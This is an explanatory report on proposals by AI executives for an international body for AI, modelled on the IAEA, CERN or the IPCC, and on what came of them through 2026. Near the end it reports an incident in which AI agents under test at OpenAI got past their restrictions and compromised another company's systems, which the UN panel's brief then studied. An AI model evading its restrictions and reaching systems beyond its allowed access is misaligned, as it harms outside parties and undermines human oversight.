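# AI executives' calls for an IAEA or a CERN for artificial intelligence

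## What the IAEA and CERN do, and what borrowing them for AI would mean

Since 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies have said that advanced AI needs an international institution, usually citing one of two existing bodies as a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons. CERN, near Geneva, is a particle physics laboratory funded and run jointly by its member states, nearly all of them European. OpenAI's 2023 post on superintelligence used the IAEA as its model, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a CERN for AI. Both names are familiar and respected, so an executive can invoke either without committing to much. What did the executives ask for, and did their companies act on it in their own dealings with governments?

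Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes it as AI "competitive with humans in every cognitive domain". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

### The IAEA: technology in return for inspection

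Under the Statute of the IAEA (1956), which came into force on 29 July 1957, a member state can ask the agency for fuel, equipment or expertise for a civilian nuclear project. If the agency's Board of Governors approves, Article XI requires the state to sign an agreement promising not to use the help to further any military purpose and to submit the project to safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, material accounting and inspections. Outside its own projects, the agency may apply safeguards only at the request of the states concerned. Inspection therefore began as a condition of receiving help, which no state was obliged to seek.

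The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) broadened the safeguards that many states must accept. States that join it without nuclear weapons accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency safeguards only specified items, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, and in the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) it checks selected facilities that those governments have volunteered. The states that already had nuclear weapons thus have the lightest obligations. This is an awkward precedent for AI because most of the leading laboratories are in the US and China, as the London policy institute Chatham House points out.

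A state first sends the IAEA design information for each nuclear facility, starting when it decides to build, and reports what nuclear material it holds. Operators keep records. Inspectors then count fuel items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and check the seals and surveillance equipment that the agency has installed. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal closing stock, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists some of the ways a state could try to hide that difference, including falsifying records, using dummy fuel elements, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of the visit.

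To judge how large a difference matters, the agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing and are conventions rather than physical limits. Advanced weapons programmes can manage with as little as 3.5 kilograms of plutonium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington non-profit.

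The agency uses a second set of numbers to decide how quickly it needs to notice a theft. The glossary estimates that a state with its factories ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, 1 to 3 months if the plutonium were still inside spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The agency therefore needs to check plutonium metal far more often than ordinary reactor fuel.

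For decades, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. The discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements exposed the weakness of that approach, and in 1993 the agency began a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the 1997 model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear activity, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors wider access. Signing is voluntary. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 47 of those had no Additional Protocol.

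All this costs surprisingly little. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The 180 member states held the total flat in cash terms, a cut of 3.8% a year against the original proposal, even though the agency reported rising demand. In May 2026 the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, noted that the draft update for 2027 was flat again.

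### Where the agency's power stops

Inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's 35-state Board. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend the state's membership privileges, but these penalties hurt only a state that still wants something from the agency.

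*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, explains that the IAEA has no authority to take action directly and can only supply information to the Security Council and to member states. Any stronger action is up to governments. The Security Council's five permanent members, which hold vetoes, are also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA cannot compel a state to join, and it cannot stop a weapons programme by force. A member may leave by giving written notice, though its obligations under project agreements continue. The agency also does not promise to catch every violation, and in its glossary it disclaims "absolute assurance" and offers "credible assurances" instead.

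Iran is the current test of the IAEA's safeguards. In June 2025 the agency's Board found that Iran had failed to resolve long-standing safeguards concerns, according to a joint statement that France, Germany, the UK and the US made a year later (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Also in June 2025, Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran has kept inspectors out of those sites ever since. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted to the Board by the Director General of the IAEA, 2026). In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

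Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters). The quarter's only inspections took place at an undamaged power plant. A document of the agency's Board (IAEA, 2026) treats the missing access as a matter of compliance and recalls a 2006 Security Council resolution that obliged Iran to suspend enrichment, so the Board was still asking twenty years later. The agency did report the problem to the body that was supposed to hear it, so it would be unfair to call this a failure of inspection. Two governments used force on their own, and afterward the agency knew less about the uranium than before.

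### CERN: a shared laboratory

CERN is a joint physics laboratory that has no inspectors and does not regulate anyone. According to Chatham House, leading physicists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied European governments after the Second World War to create a shared laboratory to rebuild the continent's science. Accelerators cost more than any one country could comfortably pay. The result was CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which came into force in September 1954.

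The Convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may have no involvement in work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its permitted activities are building and running laboratories for high-energy physics and organising cooperation among researchers. The Convention does not authorise it to license, inspect or forbid research elsewhere. CERN should try to avoid duplicating work already under way at national laboratories in member states. No member state has to hand over information whose release it considers contrary to its security.

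Each member sends up to two delegates to the governing Council and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget and new programmes need two-thirds, and admitting a new member needs unanimity. The Council's real power is over CERN's own projects. In May 2026, for example, it asked the management to prepare a decision on a larger accelerator, and the members hope to decide by 2028, as the Dutch physics institute Nikhef reported in *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026).

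CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income. For 2026, the 25 members owe a total of 1,232.1 million Swiss francs, according to CERN's table of contributions. That is more than seven times what the IAEA's regular budget provides for nuclear verification. Germany, the UK and France together supply almost half of the total and have three of the 25 votes. Governments have accepted this arrangement for seventy years, but the field they are funding has no military work and no product to sell.

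### An inspectorate or a laboratory

An inspectorate like the IAEA polices projects that other people run, while a joint laboratory like CERN does the work itself. The founders of a joint AI laboratory would also have to decide whether anyone else may go on doing the same work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early survey of the options, similarly groups possible institutions by whether they do research, development and diffusion or make and enforce international rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also treats an IAEA for AI and a CERN for AI as separate institutions, and distinguishes a laboratory for safety research from one that trains frontier models.

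Under an inspectorate, the companies would keep their models and customers but would have to accept inspections. The inspectors would need something to measure, and the usual proposal is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model or project falls under a rule. It is disputed whether computation can serve this purpose as plutonium does for the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) records that critics of the comparison also cite the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement. Like the IAEA, an AI inspectorate would have to offer states a benefit valuable enough that they would admit inspectors to get it. States would also have to sign the agreements, as they do with the IAEA, so a company that wants such a body has to persuade its own government first. Its lobbying is therefore evidence of how much it wants one.

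"A CERN for AI" is a much looser phrase. In its mildest version, the laboratory does only safety research, building tests and auditing tools that private firms have too little reason to supply. Chatham House examined this version at length in an essay and found it credible but seriously dependent on AI companies. The laboratory would probably not own the most capable systems, so its researchers would need privileged access to the companies' models and training data. Without a legal duty to share, the companies would decide how much to show. Wider access would also make it easier for someone to copy a model before anyone had tested it properly. Chatham House concluded that such a laboratory could complement national regulation but not replace it. A company could support this version with little harm to its business.

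At the other extreme, the laboratory is the only organisation that trains frontier models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* considers a national version, in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. The project would not strictly need a law against rivals, because it could create a de facto ban on frontier training elsewhere by absorbing most of the available computing power. An international laboratory that controlled as much computing power would have the same effect, and the companies whose executives praise CERN would lose their main line of work. A middle option is a laboratory that trains frontier models in competition with the companies, which would leave them in business but do nothing by itself to slow or supervise them.

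The main argument for pooling frontier AI work concerns rivalry between states. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that hostile countries could each contribute a little to a joint laboratory, see whether the others match it, and then contribute more, until the project steadies the arms race between them. The paper warns that such a laboratory could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could capture it and monopolise the technology. The laboratory would also have to abandon CERN's rule of open publication, since the paper envisages releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only once the risks look low, perhaps after better models have overtaken it. The paper found no widespread agreement on who should govern the laboratory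 or how it could satisfy everyone with a stake in it.

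## OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the IAEA before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Six days later, he and two of his co-founders developed the comparison into a written proposal. The hearing was mostly about domestic rules. In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the US government might license and test AI models above a threshold of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He mentioned global coordination only as one of several areas where companies could work with governments.

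Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, and asked how a US agency could deal with AI from abroad. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, had already called in The Economist for an international agency. He thought companies might welcome one because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Altman then said that the US should "lead here and do things first", but that an effective system would have to be global. He admitted that this sounded naive but cited the IAEA as a precedent.

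Altman thought an IAEA for AI could work because frontier models depend on advanced chips, and the US has power over companies in the narrow supply chain that produces them. The US could therefore set standards that other countries would need to adopt. The IAEA, by contrast, grew out of a US offer to help other countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

### The post of 22 May

Quartz noted that Altman had asked at the hearing for a new US agency to license large models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also proposed a separate regime for systems more capable than people. The three founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They argued that the world could not simply react to events when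 superintelligence might threaten human existence. They offered "initial thinking" on coordination among the leading developers, an international authority, and research into making superintelligence safe.

The founders suggested two forms of coordination. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, which is close to what people now call a CERN for AI, though the founders did not use that name. Or there could be a collective agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year.

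Such a cap would probably have hurt OpenAI more than anything else in the post, because the company was then ahead of its competitors. The founders named no rate and did not explain how to measure capability. Computation is easier to measure, but capping it would not hold capability to a fixed pace, because better training methods can produce more capability from the same amount of computation. A cap on capability itself would need tests that rival companies and governments all accepted.

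"We are likely to eventually need something like an IAEA," OpenAI's founders wrote. They proposed an authority to oversee any AI effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a system, and impose security requirements. The founders hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical.

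These powers go well beyond those of the IAEA, which does not decide whether a power station may open. The proposed authority would have had a say in whether a company could release its main product, a role closer to that of a regulator that certifies aircraft. The founders also offered governments no equivalent of the IAEA's help with civilian nuclear projects, and the only reason they gave governments to let inspectors in was protection from a common danger.

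The proposed authority would have depended on technical safety research, which the post covers in two sentences. IAEA inspectors can check plutonium against a declared amount, but inspectors testing a superintelligence against safety standards would first need to know what a safe one looks like, which the founders called an open research question.

### From voluntary measures to an agency

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed that companies first agree voluntarily to adopt some of what such an agency might one day require. Individual countries could then put those requirements into effect, and governments would found the international agency last.

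A month later, Altman (2023) gave senators a fuller account of the first two stages in *Questions for the Record*. He saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies on testing before release, showing where content came from, and trust and safety. For future generations of the most capable models, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing, which he compared to the rules for air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. A licensed company might have to assess a model's risks before releasing it and adopt state-of-the-art security. How to define the models that needed a licence and how to spare smaller firms were still open questions.

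Durbin asked Altman in writing which guardrails and regulations he supported. Altman endorsed efforts to harmonise standards, including the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, but did not mention an international agency. This is a little surprising, since Durbin had raised the problem of international authority with him five weeks before.

The founders had least to report about the last stage. They left open:

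- which countries would belong, and whether the authority could work without China
- its legal basis, such as a treaty or a UN resolution
- what would happen to a company or state that refused inspection
- who would pay
- when it should start, beyond the word "eventually"

The founders also did not specify the threshold that would decide whom the authority covered. They wanted "strong public oversight" and thought people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design such a process, though OpenAI planned to experiment with one. They called their ideas a starting point, and such gaps are easy to forgive in a post of fewer than a thousand words, but leaving them open for the next two years is harder to excuse.

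### Why only future systems

The authority would not have regulated OpenAI's existing products. Companies and open-source projects could build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The founders judged that current systems were about as risky as other internet technologies, and that society's likely ways of handling those risks seemed appropriate. They also feared that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would weaken the focus on the systems that worried them. They thought the authority should concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

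Critics at the time objected that talk of distant catastrophe distracted from rules for the AI already on sale, and some suspected a commercial motive. At the May hearing, senators had raised many problems that an authority for superintelligence would not address. Marsha Blackburn asked how OpenAI would pay musicians whose songs it trained on. Amy Klobuchar worried about the survival of local newspapers, and also about election misinformation. She had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place, and the tweet it wrote sent voters to an invented address. Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed rules for particular uses of AI, strictest for the riskiest, that could have applied to products already on the market.

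OpenAI's own conduct gave the critics some support. At the end of May, while in London, Altman clashed with the European Union over its planned rules, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). The founders had coherent reasons for wanting strict rules for superintelligence and lighter ones for chatbots, and they may have been sincere. But the distinction was also convenient for OpenAI, because the strict rules would not affect the company until it had built something that crossed an undefined threshold.

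The founders did not want to stop the development of superintelligence. They expected it to bring astonishing economic growth and help with many of the world's problems, and they thought trying to prevent it would be risky and difficult. They argued that the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of developers was rising fast. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

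This argument is also a problem for the founders' own proposed authority, which would have to find every project above the threshold, including any that a government wanted to hide. The IAEA had the same problem with undeclared nuclear material. The founders could fairly say that their plan needed less surveillance than a ban, since inspecting a few enormous data centres is easier than watching every developer on earth. But if costs keep falling, as they predicted, more developers could reach a dangerous level of capability, and the authority's task would become more like enforcing a ban, which they thought might be impossible.

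### The world tour

Altman spent the following weeks promoting the idea abroad. In Abu Dhabi on 6 June he spoke of "existential risk" and cited the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails on a very dangerous technology. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023) quotes him calling this a "nuanced message", because AI was "not that dangerous today" but could become dangerous fast. He hoped the United Arab Emirates would play a real role. Another speaker, Andrew Jackson, who ran an AI company with ties to the Emirati security establishment, predicted that the country would be "central to AI regulation globally".

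In Seoul three days later, Altman said that very powerful systems required global cooperation because their impact was global, according to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI reaches out to China for AI safety guidelines*. On 10 June he addressed a conference in Beijing by video and called on China to help shape safety guidelines. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that some of the experts there wanted an international legal framework for AI but expected the technological "decoupling" of the US and China to hinder it. The same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

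The tour suggests that Altman had in mind a broad membership that could include China and a Gulf autocracy. He had told the Senate that the US should go first. The US could start an institution that other countries joined later, but someone would have to decide how much say those countries got.

### Repetition and retreat, 2024 and 2025

Altman repeated the idea for about a year after the tour but developed it only a little. By the spring of 2025 he had given up on the idea of a national licensing agency, which was meant to come before an international one in the 2023 plan.

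In February 2024, Sam Altman spoke by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai and again called for a body like the IAEA. He said that the industry should not lead its own regulation and that "at some point in the next few years" the world would need an action plan with real support behind it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). He also thought the UAE was well placed to lead the formation of a global watchdog. The Circuit's *Sam Altman* (2024) pointed out that he was then trying to raise trillions of dollars for AI chips and was reportedly courting the UAE as an investor. If the UAE financed OpenAI's expansion, it would have a conflict of interest in founding a body meant to inspect the company.

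He was more specific in May 2024, at an online event of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He imagined countries building their own AI data centres while accepting "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic potential harms, as they do for nuclear material. According to the official transcript, Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he favoured a US-led but "fairly broadly inclusive" coalition to shape where such infrastructure goes. He also thought the US should try hard to reach an agreement with China on the highest-level safety issues. He offered these as personal views and said more than once that the subject lay outside his expertise.

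Altman also had doubts about one of the thresholds in the 2023 post. He told Brookings that much smaller models might one day do "quite impactful things", so he preferred safety tests for fairly powerful models and special rules for any that proved capable of serious harm. Asked whether regulation should address present or future harms, he said it had to address both and that each camp was wrong to dismiss the other. He was unsure how Congress would enact anything. The voluntary stage had at least begun, since OpenAI had added outside testers and, more recently, audits to its release process.

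On a podcast the same month, Altman described the international agency in more detail than in the post. It would examine the most powerful systems and ensure that they underwent reasonable safety testing, for example to check that they could not escape human control and improve themselves. One host raised the common complaint that large companies can afford to lobby and comply with rules while startups cannot. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he replied that he would be fine with a threshold that covered only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion. That threshold would spare startups, but it would also have exempted GPT-4, on which ChatGPT then ran, and it was hard to reconcile with his remark at Brookings that small models might become dangerous too.

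The agency Altman described on the podcast was also less intrusive than the authority of 2023. It would test what a model did without necessarily looking inside it. He compared these tests to those an aircraft must pass before certification, and counted plans to audit a company's source code and model weights among the "crazy proposals". The agency's tasks did not include limiting the yearly growth of capability. Altman wanted an agency to handle the large risks because he thought detailed rules written into law would be wrong within 12 months. He worried about doing too little, but was "super nervous" about overreach and thought even slightly too much regulation could be a mistake.

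In a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, which Axios (2024) summarised, Altman called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" to make sure that a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. Global governance came last of his four priorities, after security, infrastructure and commercial diplomacy. He recalled his earlier proposal for an IAEA and offered a second possible model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which the US government established in 1998 to coordinate the internet's domain names. ICANN has no inspectors and does not verify safety, so the two examples left it unclear what kind of body Altman wanted. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* welcomed the attention to cybersecurity and export controls but called those measures insufficient on their own.

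At the TED conference in April 2025, TED's head, Chris Anderson, asked Altman whether he still believed in the safety agency he had proposed to the Senate, which could refuse licences. Altman answered that he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it "quite the right policy proposal". According to The Singju Post's transcript, he still wanted external safety testing for very advanced models but suggested that the companies themselves might put together the right framework. He did not rule out an international agency, which Anderson had not asked about, but he no longer backed the licensing on which his second stage had depended.

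A month later, Altman testified before the Senate again, at a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from what he said in 2023. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave had urged a hands-off approach. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman cited the IAEA again in July 2026, naming it in the Financial Times as one of several models for a US-led international forum.

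## The 2023 proposals by Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt for a scientific panel on AI

In October 2023, five months after OpenAI's founders proposed an inspectorate, Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt made a much more modest proposal for a panel of experts that would report to governments on AI but have no power to inspect companies or forbid them from doing anything. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running Inflection AI, a competitor of OpenAI, at the time. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011.

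Suleyman and Schmidt modeled their proposed panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up to give climate negotiators a common account of the science. The IPCC reviews published research and reports on what scientists know, what they don't, and what governments could do about climate change. It does no research of its own and has no power over emissions. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, also spoke that month of an IPCC-like body as a first step.

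### The larger plan of August 2023

Suleyman had proposed such a panel two months earlier as part of a far more ambitious plan. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), an essay for Foreign Affairs, he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that a handful of companies controlled AI so completely that governments could not govern it without them. They wanted the companies to attend international summits and sign any agreements, but states would keep a final veto. They also thought the comparison with nuclear arms control was becoming outdated, because AI models are much easier to copy or steal than nuclear weapons and belong to companies rather than governments.

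Suleyman and Bremmer wanted at least three institutions:

- a global scientific body like the IPCC, to assess what AI can do and what risks it poses
- an arrangement between the US and China to slow the spread of dangerous systems, with a third party policing the rules and perhaps monitoring advanced chips and data centres as inspectors do in arms control
- a Geotechnology Stability Board to respond to AI crises, on the pattern of the Financial Stability Board, through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators watch for threats to the financial system

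The Geotechnology Stability Board would have been able to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone had uploaded to the internet, or direct national authorities to do so. Suleyman and Bremmer also wanted regulators to have direct access to companies' core technology, and developers to have to prove their systems safe. They expected licensing and product registration within a few years. Suleyman's company, Inflection, had signed voluntary safety pledges in July, but he and Bremmer called such pledges "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". These were substantial constraints for the head of an AI company to propose. However, he and Bremmer did not name a third party that Washington and Beijing would both trust.

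They argued that the scientific body was needed because effective policy is impossible if nobody can agree on what AI is or how much harm it might do. The IPCC had supplied a baseline for climate talks, and its AI counterpart would do the same for negotiations on AI. In August, Suleyman wanted these shared facts to be a foundation for enforcement, which he also described.

### The International Panel on AI Safety

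By October only the scientific body remained, and Suleyman and Schmidt named it the International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), published in the Financial Times on 19 October. They wrote that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of what AI was, how fast it was developing and where the worst risks lay, and that this needed fixing before anyone rushed into "over-regulating". The panel would track which models existed, what they could do, who was deploying them and where they might be in three years. Suleyman and Schmidt proposed it as a practical outcome for the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

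Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a summary of the design, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Suleyman, Schmidt and Bremmer wrote it with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; and Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat. Altman and Hassabis did not sign it.

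The seven wanted experts from around the world, free of commercial bias and political interference, and funding stable enough to allow "complete analytic independence". The panel would cover only safety and security and avoid acquiring authority to regulate or make policy. Suleyman and Schmidt had also said that computer scientists and researchers should run it, not diplomats or political appointees. They thought it could avoid conflicts of interest and remain cheap by staying out of policy and original research. However, the Carnegie summary did include a task close to original research, helping to produce measures of AI capability where no agreed ones existed. This might have been the panel's most influential work, since the choice of measures affects which models look dangerous.

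Like a CERN for AI safety, the panel would have depended on AI companies for access, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. The seven authors promised to protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing in detail. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that a trusted body would create an expectation of openness even before any law required it. If a company refused full access, the panel would rely on public information, so a company could have supported the panel without disclosing anything new.

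The seven listed funding, international support, governance and protection from political controversy as matters for further discussion. They gave no launch date. They wanted to draw on talent from the private sector but set no conflict-of-interest rules for those recruits, a surprising gap in a plan that depended on impartiality.

The panel would "initially" be purely fact-finding, and Suleyman and Schmidt hoped that it could lead to further cooperation. They did not mention the stability board or the arrangement with China. Perhaps Suleyman had picked the part that governments were most likely to accept, since he and Schmidt called it "above all achievable", though it was also the part that would have burdened the companies least.

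### The International AI Safety Report

Governments agreed to something similar within two weeks. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, called for a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of AI science in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October. A week later, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced that the countries at Bletchley, including the US and China, had agreed and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, would chair the first report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research on frontier AI and suggesting priorities for more. The team would produce no new material and recommend no policies.

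The result, now called the International AI Safety Report, is a series of publications rather than an institution. The UK commissions it, and its secretariat is in the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the sustainable development institute IISD. The first full edition appeared in 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition and had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. IISD's list of the panel's countries includes China but not the US.

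The proposed panel would give governments less control than the IPCC does, whose member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists would have more freedom, but governments could more easily ignore a report they had not approved.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has since created a standing body closer to what the seven authors had described. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by adopting, without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel publishes a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report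 every year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may not deal with military AI.

The General Assembly was stricter about conflicts of interest than the executives had been. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep the disclosures up to date. The Assembly was less careful about funding. The secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and the Assembly encouraged voluntary contributions, including from the private sector, provided they are public. An AI company may therefore help pay for a panel that assesses its products, and this arrangement is less stable than the funding Suleyman and his co-authors wanted. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in its 2027–28 session.

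Secretary-General António Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Inquirer Plus. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, as the UN recorded in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The US and Paraguay voted against. The US called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of the experts are from the US. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. Members must disclose such interests, but the disclosure rules don't keep anyone off the panel.

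Bengio became co-chair alongside Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, so he now leads both of the main international assessments of AI. On 1 July 2026 the panel released its *Preliminary Report*, which covers seven fields, including economics, human rights and child safety as well as the security risks that IPAIS would have concentrated on. The panel's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Bengio went further in the accompanying press release, saying that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

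In September the panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI got past their restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems. The brief appeared about two months after the incident ended, whereas the IPCC's main assessments take years. But the panel could not demand evidence from OpenAI. It relied on what the two companies disclosed, on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and on wider research. The brief reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power as options for decision-makers, but made no recommendations. UN officials had no say over the findings, according to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

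### Did the executives' proposal lead to these bodies?

Both bodies look a lot like IPAIS, but there is little evidence that they came from it. Sunak credited the IPCC in both of his speeches and did not mention Suleyman or Schmidt. The timing also counts against the Financial Times article as his source. On the morning of the article's date, *UK to launch international AI advisory group at Bletchley Park Summit* (2023) reported that Downing Street already planned a group of rotating experts modelled on the UN's climate panel. British officials could have taken the idea from the Foreign Affairs essay, published two months earlier. They could equally have thought of it themselves, since the IPCC is an obvious precedent for having scientists advise governments on a global risk.

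The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended the UN panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Bremmer, who had co-written both the Foreign Affairs essay and the Carnegie proposal, was a member of that body. The executives' idea might have reached the UN through him, but he was one of several dozen members, so his membership doesn't establish that it did.

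### Evidence first, or rules first

A panel cannot stop a company from acting, and some critics think the UN's panel also draws attention away from the people who could. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel's September brief treated the incident at OpenAI mainly as a fault in the model rather than a company's failure at ordinary security and oversight. They argued that liability for corporate misconduct was reason enough to act, and that no one needed to settle a disputed question about catastrophe first.

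They were a little hard on the panel. It did blame neglected cybersecurity basics in its press release, and it discussed civil liability in the brief, though it warned that courts would struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counted as reasonable care. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train it. Complaints about framing matter more because the panel has no powers beyond description.

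Defenders of a panel reply that regulators need agreed evidence first. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and Suleyman and Schmidt said much the same. They have a point, because OpenAI's founders had left their own threshold undefined, and governments that disagree about the danger are unlikely to agree on inspectors. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former UN negotiator on AI for developing countries, cited climate change and biodiversity as cases where trusted science helped governments act together. He warned that scientific bodies wither if they lose their political legitimacy or independence.

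The scientists on the UN panel warned in July that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Suleyman and Bremmer made a similar argument in 2023, writing that governments must prevent some of AI's harms because they might be irreversible. Speaking to UN News (2026), Ressa questioned whether member states would act.

On the day the Financial Times article appeared, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called regulation of AI research premature and accused its supporters of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", according to PYMNTS's *Ex-Google CEO Wants World to Treat AI Like Climate Change*. The charge fits IPAIS poorly, because the panel could not issue or refuse licences and so would be of little use for shutting out competitors. A more plausible worry is that the panel would delay regulation. New models appear every few months,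 so there will always be something that regulators do not yet understand, and neither the Financial Times article nor the Carnegie summary named a finding that should lead governments to stop studying AI and start restricting it.

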